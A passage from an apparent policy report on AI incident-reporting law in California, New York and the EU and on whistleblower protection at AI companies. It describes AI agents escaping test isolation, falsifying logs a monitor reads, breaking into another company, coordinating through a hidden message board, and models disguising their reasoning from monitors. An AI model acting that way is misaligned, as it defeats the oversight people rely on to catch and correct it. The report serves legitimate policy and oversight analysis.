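California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send. It may forward them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a training run or inspect a developer's logs. New York's office can also adopt rules and may consider requiring further information after an incident. Large developers will pay its running costs, which should help it avoid the funding shortage that left NASA fully processing only about a fifth of its aviation reports.

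### A test escape in which nobody gets hurt

Suppose a developer is measuring how well an AI model can hack. The agents are supposed to stay offline, but they find a gap in the network filter and reach the internet. Staff notice and stop the test, and nobody gets hurt. The table covers this event and two more serious versions of it, and shows whether the developer would probably have to report each one.

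| What the agents do | California and New York | EU, general-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the internet openly | No | Probably not |
| Also falsify the log that a monitor reads | Possibly | Unclear |
| Also break into another company and copy its data | No, unless they deceived the developer or did enormous damage | Probably, within five days |

California and New York define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. One clause covers accessing, altering or stealing an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". In the example, nobody touches the weights. Even if the agents had copied the developer's most valuable AI model to a stranger's server, this clause would not require a report unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

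Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Both laws define such a risk by what the AI model does and how much damage follows. The conduct includes evading the developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so the escape and the break-in both seem to qualify. But the risk must be of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Copied data might count as property, because both laws include intangible property, but few thefts would come near $1 billion.

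The clause requires "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The more natural reading is that a risk of killing 50 people has not materialised until harm on that scale has occurred. But the clause does not state that the harm must itself reach the threshold, so an attorney general could argue that a small break-in was the first part of a catastrophic risk materialising.

The clause on loss of control does not apply either, because it requires a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and here there is neither. The law also does not define loss of control, so a developer could also argue that it never lost control because staff were able to end the test.

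The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Agents that use an open gap and write plainly about doing so have bypassed a control, but they have not obviously deceived anyone. The clause fits well in the version where they falsify a log.

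The legislatures then added two conditions. One is that the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is sensible because developers ought to test whether their AI models will deceive them, and having to file a legal report whenever a test elicited deception would discourage testing. A developer might claim that the exception also covers a hacking test, because the model was supposed to break through defences. But "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, which a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit. The exception would not cover an ordinary training run either, such as the one in which OpenAI's agent reached a chatbot in September.

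The other condition is harder to apply. The deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the laws do not specify what the increase is measured against. The false outputs that outside investigators found after the Hugging Face breach were all small experiments, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that they demonstrated no increase in catastrophic risk. Others could reply that the clause was meant to cover AI models that will tamper with records while attacking a real company. A developer has to decide for itself whether an incident meets this condition, before anyone outside the company knows that the question has arisen.

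The harm thresholds therefore exclude far more than the exception for evaluations does. This is odd because the California Legislature's findings describe prompt reports as a way for the government to respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, which suggests an early warning. The 24-hour deadline has the same problem, since it applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death, and an event must first meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Read literally, the 24-hour duty might not apply if agents seized control of a hospital's network and nobody had yet been injured, unless the agents had also deceived their developer.

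### The same test under European law

The Code of Practice, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets four deadlines according to what the AI model's involvement led to:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

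A cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. If the agents break into another company, that is a cyberattack, and the developer would probably have to report it within five days. If they only reach the internet, the duty to report depends on whether the breach is "serious". The developer's own isolation has failed, but a few harmless requests to a public website would be hard to call serious. Tampering with a log falls somewhere between these two cases.

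A company that does not follow the Code has more grounds to dispute that it must report an incident. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not list cyberattacks separately. A provider could argue that copying some files damaged no property, so the Act did not require a report.

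The Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before an AI model goes on the market. However, a recital in its preamble refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. The Code's commitment covers the "entire model lifecycle", so developers that follow the Code should probably report an attack by an unreleased AI model. Other developers could rely on the exemption, though it is much weaker if the agents use a model that is already on the market.

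The high-risk rules would not require a report, even after they take effect, because an agent in a hacking test is not a product that anyone has put on the market for a high-risk purpose. The European Commission (2025) states that its draft guidance on those rules does not cover the separate duty for general-purpose models, so a developer can't use the guidance to resolve the questions above.

### When the clock starts

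California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. Discovery could mean the day staff first see the event or the day someone concludes that it fits the definition. Under the second interpretation, a developer that is slow to assess the event gets more time to report it.

New York's law handles this better because a company cannot postpone the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident has occurred. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The EU Code of Practice counts from when the developer becomes aware that its AI model was involved, and it also covers cases where the developer suspects this "with reasonable likelihood".

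The date from which the deadlines run would have mattered in the summer of 2026. Suppose New York's law had been in force and the message board that OpenAI's responders found on 27 June had met the definition. If the deadlines had run from that day, the New York report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the breach of Hugging Face began, and the California report on 12 July, while the breach was under way. If they had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the breach to its agents, the reports would have been due on 23 July and 4 August. Only a report in June could have brought in an outsider before the damage, but in June nobody had been injured and no catastrophe had occurred.

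A five-day European deadline counted from 20 July would have expired on 25 July. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, so the deadlines would not have sped up that disclosure. They might have made more difference to Google, which took about seven weeks to make its intrusions public.

None of these provisions requires the developer to tell the victim. In the Medicare case, even if the developer had promptly reported to a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento, the regulator would have had to pass the report on for it to reach the Australian agency. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require notice to the victim, but this generally depends on what data the intruder reached.

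### Failures that nobody has listed

Legislatures have to describe incidents in advance, so they can only list failures they have already imagined. SB 53 includes stolen weights, loss of control and deception because people had worried about these for years. Nobody had thought of agents leaving notes for one another on an internal service. The first note, in May, was a request for a file. It involved no theft or obvious deception, and it would not have been reportable under any of the four regimes.

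Near misses are also largely outside the Code of Practice's reporting rules. A developer reporting a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring of AI models on the market, such as data on near misses, but this information is not part of the initial report. A near miss without a serious incident does not have to be reported.

The list also affects which existing harms count. Suppose a chatbot flatters a troubled user into a delusion and the user is hospitalized. The European list includes serious harm to mental health, so the developer might have to report the case within 15 days if its chatbot contributed. The same case would almost certainly fall outside the definition in California and New York, because one hospitalization is far below the catastrophic threshold and excessive agreeableness is not a loss of control in the usual sense.

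The reporting forms in California and New York have much the same flaw as the draft standard form discussed earlier, because both states require the reporter to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Members of the public may use the same channels, so a company whose systems had been attacked could file a report itself. But the state offices that receive the reports only have to review those from developers, and may choose whether to review those from the public.

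The European rules help with unlisted failures in one respect, because developers must track and document serious incidents as well as report them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission is concerned that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of it, so it considers it essential that providers track such information beforehand. The Code also commits developers to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders about any reporting channels. A developer that does this will have a better record of unfamiliar signals, even if most of them never require a report.

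In California and New York, a warning could also come through the regular summaries that large developers must send, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their AI models. A careful assessment might cover agents that improvise ways to communicate. But developers only have to summarise assessments that exist, so a signal that nobody assessed will not appear. The laws also do not define "internal use", so a developer could claim that an evaluation does not count.

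### A broader definition and its costs

New York's legislature first passed a much broader definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "safety incident" to include a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the theft or escape of model weights. The definition made no exception for evaluations and did not require an injury, only that the event provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

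In the example, nobody asked the agents to go online, and a control had failed. People could still have disputed whether the escape was evidence of an increased risk, but the developer would have had to consider the question. Failure to report could have cost up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. The compromise that followed replaced New York's definition with California's but kept the 72-hour deadline.

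The case against the broader text is that it would have produced too many reports. AI models constantly do things nobody asked for, and most of these are trivial. Suppose that six developers each recorded 50 possible incidents a week. The recipient would get 15,600 reports a year, and at three hours each, reading them would take about 27 full-time analysts. If 20 of those reports mattered, that would be one in 780. A broad definition, like a low decision threshold on a software monitor, therefore produces many false alarms for each report that matters.

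The penalties would have encouraged over-reporting. If filing a report costs a company $5,000 in staff time and failing to file risks a $10 million penalty, the company saves money by reporting any event with more than a 0.05% chance of leading to that penalty. There was no penalty for a pointless report. Lawyers might also write defensively, sending many reports that each disclose as little as possible. Both versions of New York's law require a "short and plain statement", which can contain very little detail.

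NASA's aviation reporting system receives several times as many reports, which suggests that volume alone is manageable. But its reporters are mostly pilots, and the FAA's protection gives them a reason to be frank. A developer under a legal duty is reporting to people who may help to penalise it. New York's office must consider sending reports, where appropriate, to the attorney general, who brings the penalty cases. According to act legal, the European Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is reassuring but offers much less protection than the FAA's immunity.

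A regulator could cover more than a narrow list of incidents without receiving too many reports if it kept urgent, detailed reports for serious incidents and collected the rest in a monthly list with one line for each event. To decide what belongs on the list, it could require developers to write down the assumptions that a test's safety depends on, and then to report every assumption that turned out to be false. Anthropic assumed that the AI models in its tests had no internet access. OpenAI assumed that separate runs would stay separate and, in September, that its agent could not reach the live internet. This rule would have made all three failures reportable, even if no legislator had foreseen a failure involving a message board.

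Developers could evade such a rule by writing fewer or vaguer assumptions, so a regulator would probably need to require a minimum set covering matters such as network access and contact between agents. The rule would still miss assumptions that nobody thought to write down. New York's office may be able to try a rule like this, because the final law lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

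### What the public can learn about reports in 2026

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use through its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page gives no count of either and does not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta reported any of the intrusions described earlier. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists have no right to see them.

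The first official figures should come from an annual report that the office must produce from 1 January 2027. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are so few frontier developers, those limits may leave little beyond a total. Enforcement should be easier to see, because the attorney general must bring a civil action for the state to collect a penalty.

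New York will have no mandatory reports until its law takes effect. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets the first annual report for 2028. In Europe, the Commission published its draft guidance on high-risk systems in September 2025 and a reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template follows the Code's list of information to report. The Code's commitment on incidents provides for reports to the authorities, but not for a public version of them or a published total.

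The duty on general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could start enforcing it on 2 August 2026. The duty therefore covered the July breach, subject to the doubts about testing, but the Commission could not yet have used these powers to demand information about the breach.

If California's first total, for 2026, is zero, that could mean either that developers ignored the law or that they followed it exactly, since none of the intrusions disclosed that year is known to have injured anyone.

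## Whistleblowing at AI companies: agreements, channels and legal protection

Legal duties to report AI incidents fall on companies, so an employee who thinks their employer has wrongly kept an incident quiet, or has dismissed a danger that no statute lists, needs another way to report it. In whistleblowing, an insider discloses a danger or wrong through a protected channel or outside the normal chain of command. Until the spring of 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose a great deal of money by whistleblowing.

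### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts at nearly $2 million.

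OpenAI backed down because of press coverage; the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. The company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers, released most former employees from it, and said it would not take away vested equity. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the agreements prevented, because the people who signed had promised not to mention the agreements.

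In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism over risks, or take away equity because of it
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise
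- to let staff criticise the company openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Companies have moved furthest on the first request. Besides OpenAI's reversal, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. Such clauses still exist elsewhere in the industry. Meta secured an order that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, from disparaging the company. A British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. In its defence, Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.

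### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws did not help the people who signed the letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. For example, OpenAI's agents built a message board in May 2026, and an engineer who reported it to a state official that month could not have named a law that the notes on it violated.

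A company can also break its own safety policy without breaking the law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, warned in its *Call on AI Companies* (2025) that reporting such a breach might not be protected. An employee would have a claim only if the company's whistleblowing policy covered these reports and gave staff rights they could enforce in court.

California's SB 53 has since narrowed both gaps. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking one is now illegal. It also protects employees who warn of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. This protection is broader than the company's own reporting duty, which in most cases applies only after somebody has been hurt. An employee could be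 protected for warning about a danger that the company does not yet have to report.

The table compares SB 53 with the protection in European law and in the bill before the US Congress.

| | SB 53 (California) | Whistleblower Directive (EU) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
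| Subject of the report | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A security weakness, a breach of federal AI law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
| Recipient | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | The federal government, among others |
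| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Still pending in November 2026 |

### California's protection for safety staff

SB 53 covers few people. A researcher who tests AI models for dangerous abilities is clearly covered. An engineer who maintains the shared service on which the agents left their notes may not be, although that engineer could be the first to see the notes. Staff at a contractor that builds tests, such as Irregular, are probably excluded.

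Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation, and share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

These timelines are slow compared with the pace of events in 2026. If an employee had used such a channel on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders found the message board, the first update would have been due in late July, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The directors might not have seen the report until September. A company can respond much faster, and the quarterly rule at least stops a manager from keeping a complaint from the board indefinitely.

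Anonymity also protects a reporter less when few people know about the problem. If only six people knew, a manager who reads the anonymous report has six suspects, and the writing style or technical detail may point to one of them. A promise to conceal the reporter's name works best when many people share the concern, which is also when reporters have the least need for it.

Under SB 53, an employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This could matter a lot, because employers rarely cite a safety complaint as the reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal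 had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation. Even SB 53's easier standard might not have helped her, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not normally cover child safety.

### European law and the bill in Congress

The European directive covers more people than SB 53 but protects only reports of lawbreaking. However, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a report that a provider ignored a danger could count as a report of lawbreaking. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or when a breach may pose an imminent danger to the public interest.

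The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to report suspected breaches and answer officials' questions anonymously. The directive's protection for reports about the AI Act did not begin until August 2026. Even now, a researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office but probably could not use European employment law against an American employer.

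The US bill would protect reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and the bill was still pending in November.

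The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies. That may help a new version, though the existing bill has not passed despite support from both parties.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken existing protection. It would set federal rules for the most capable AI systems. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office of a co-author of the package the bill came from says federal rules would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Whether SB 53's employee provisions survived would depend on the bill's final wording. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by stating that the federal law leaves state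 whistleblower protections in place.

### Internal channels that staff do not trust

Most concerns never reach a public authority, because employees usually tell a colleague or a manager first. For example, the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the July breach emailed executives. The quality of a company's internal reporting channel therefore affects far more warnings than the law does.

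AIWI's *AI Companies* compares how open OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI are about their whistleblowing systems. All six disclose that they have a policy. According to the scorecard as of June 2026, only OpenAI had published the full text, which it did after the dispute over its exit agreements, and none had published figures on how its system worked in practice.

AIWI asks companies for their whistleblowing policy, including who may use it, which concerns it covers, who investigates and how long the investigation may take. It also asks for evidence of results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and the share of reporters who later left the company. AIWI argues that such a policy contains no trade secrets, which seems right. The EU Code of Practice gives publishing the policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

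Publishing whistleblowing policies would help outsiders compare them, but many employees do not know or understand their own company's policy. AIWI found this at several companies when it interviewed current and former insiders. One person said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected a report to have "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". According to a former insider, managers would automatically learn that an employee had attended training on whistleblowing, which could discourage people before they have anything to report.

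AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and insiders who talk to an organisation for whistleblowers may be unusually distrustful. But the reasons they gave resemble those in the earlier research on employee silence, which found that both fear and a sense of futility were common. A law against dismissal does little to encourage someone to report if they expect to lose interesting projects or think nobody will read the report.

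The Future of Life Institute's record of disputes at each company is harder to use. In late 2025 it listed past conflicts at OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. As with Edmondson's error counts, an empty record may only mean that staff keep quiet. The entries also cover different subjects. The newest Google case concerns a supervisor's alleged drunkenness, which gives some evidence of how the company treats complaints but little of how it would handle a warning about an AI model.

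### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety employees for mishandling sensitive information. All three had recently posted about AI safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

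Korbak and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the breach. It also said it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

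Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the company was still developing its rules for the METR investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. They said she had asked for that access to be removed, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

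Outsiders can't determine who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information and may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but it could still tell the three in writing what they did wrong. The three say OpenAI never raised with them one of the allegations now circulating, which concerns a memo shared at board level. The rules on contact with METR as they stood in August, together with the messages Korbak sent, would probably settle his case.

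The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right about the dismissals. If staff don't know which conduct led to them, the cautious response is to tell outside evaluators less. Korbak and colleagues say people they used to work with have become afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and Wang's public warning that others "could be next" may have added to the fear. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. According to thezvi, OpenAI says it strongly supports the letter's recommendations, but a written rule would be better evidence of that support.

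The case also shows a gap in SB 53. The law does not protect disclosures to METR, because METR is not a government authority and has no power over anyone at OpenAI. The 2024 letter had called for a route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and METR is one. It could understand a technical warning faster than most attorneys general. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of recipients and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

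### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led work on OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that the company's culture was too risky, as The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

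Robinson mainly criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He thought this approach relied on optimism that the company could always solve a problem after it appeared. He wanted AI companies to borrow more from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, which build in several independent safeguards. He also wanted new science to ensure that AI models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before companies build much more capable systems.

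According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and expanding real-time monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". There is evidence for this, including the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But the September pause came after an agent had reached the internet, so it also fits the reactive approach Robinson criticised. The reply would be stronger if OpenAI could point to a pause that came before any failure.

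The essay, as reported, relied on incidents that were already public. Robinson added an interpretation based on having seen many launches from inside. This interpretation could lead to double-loop learning, since it questions the assumption that the company can fix problems as they arise. It is also easier to dismiss than a specific report, because no single log or test result would prove it right.

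According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that this was next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. Resigning freed him to speak publicly, but OpenAI lost one of the people best placed to notice new problems.

### The November reports about unreleased models

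*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones, while others thought the problems were fixable. Several felt that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

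The sources' most specific claim was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people checking it. In July, the agents had still written openly about cheating. If the sources are right, the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI's new safeguards depend on will become less reliable as the models improve.

Readers can't question anonymous sources, and some of Mills's sources worked outside the two companies, so she may have spoken to fewer than two dozen employees. But Korbak and colleagues had already written on the record in October that frontier models were getting harder to monitor. They quoted OpenAI's chief scientist as calling the ability to monitor written reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". People on both sides of a bitter dispute have therefore described the same general trend. The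 claim that some models invent cover stories still rests mainly on the anonymous accounts, and the companies could test it by publishing examples.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, citing delays to the training of a recent model. Anthropic accepts much of the concern by conceding that cancelling a release would not be enough. Neither reply addresses the complaint that executives underestimate the danger.

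Politicians reacted quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the following year to act "absolutely indefensible". A hearing could turn anonymous claims into sworn evidence, but only if employees were willing to identify themselves.

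### What disclosure can and cannot repair

Going outside the company helps when a signal has stopped at one of the later stages. Suppose staff notice 60% of discrepancies and the internal route carries a fifth of those to a decision, for a throughput of 12%. If outside disclosure rescued a tenth of the discrepancies that were noticed but lost, throughput would rise to about 17%. It could never exceed 60%, because staff can't disclose discrepancies they haven't noticed.

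Disclosure also tends to come late, because employees usually try their managers first and may wait months for an answer before they risk their careers. The *Challenger* engineers had only one evening to argue against the launch. A protected right to write to an attorney general would have been almost useless to them that evening, though it might have helped Boisjoly six months earlier, when he wrote his memo about the O-rings. When a danger develops quickly, employees need the authority to stop the work more than the right to report the danger.

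Speaking out is riskier for some AI workers than for others. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that leading AI researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this scarcity gives them unusual power over their employers. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, although OpenAI says its policy depends on what it sees in its own technology. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there publicly supported him. Contractors who review transcripts for an hourly wage lack this power, though they may see more of what the AI models do.

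Joint statements reduce the risk to each signer. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition asking for a slower pace of AI development, and a company can hardly dismiss them all. But hundreds of people can usually agree only on a general demand. A specific report, such as one about a strange message board on a service, will probably come from one or two people, who are much easier to punish.

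A disclosure can also be wrong or harmful. An employee who sees part of a project may not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and an accurate account of how agents escaped a test might help someone repeat it. These risks are good reasons to send technical details to a confidential recipient first, but they do not justify forbidding all criticism, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. A former employee can say that a company monitors its tests badly without explaining how to exploit the weakness.

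A warning may be widely heard and still change nothing. After Coxon's resignation, senators discussed requiring AI developers to take reasonable precautions against harm, but President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). SB 53 protects people who write to California's attorney general but does not require the attorney general to investigate. The monthly updates inside the company are stronger in this respect because someone has to tell the whistleblower what the company did, even if it did nothing.

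Other industries offer some evidence about internal channels. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, in which more reports were associated with fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Openness could explain this, but well-run companies might simply have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. In a survey by the compliance firm EQS, a third of companies that had lost money through misconduct said their whistleblowing channels uncovered more than 80% of the damage. Companies can count only the damage they know about, so this figure probably overstates how much of the damage the channels uncovered.

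AIWI also cites the US financial regulator's report for 2021, in which three quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem internally. This figure supports improving internal channels, but it doesn't show how often they fail, because employees whose companies fixed the problem would have had less reason to go to the regulator.

None of these figures measures how often reports turn out to be correct, or how often reporters suffer for making them. AI companies could publish both rates. If 12 of 60 people (20%) who reported a concern had left within a year, compared with 8% of similar staff, the difference would need explaining, though unhappy employees may be more likely both to complain and to leave. A company with only three reports a year could not publish such numbers without exposing the people who made the reports. It could instead let an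 outside auditor read the files and interview the reporters, including those who have left.
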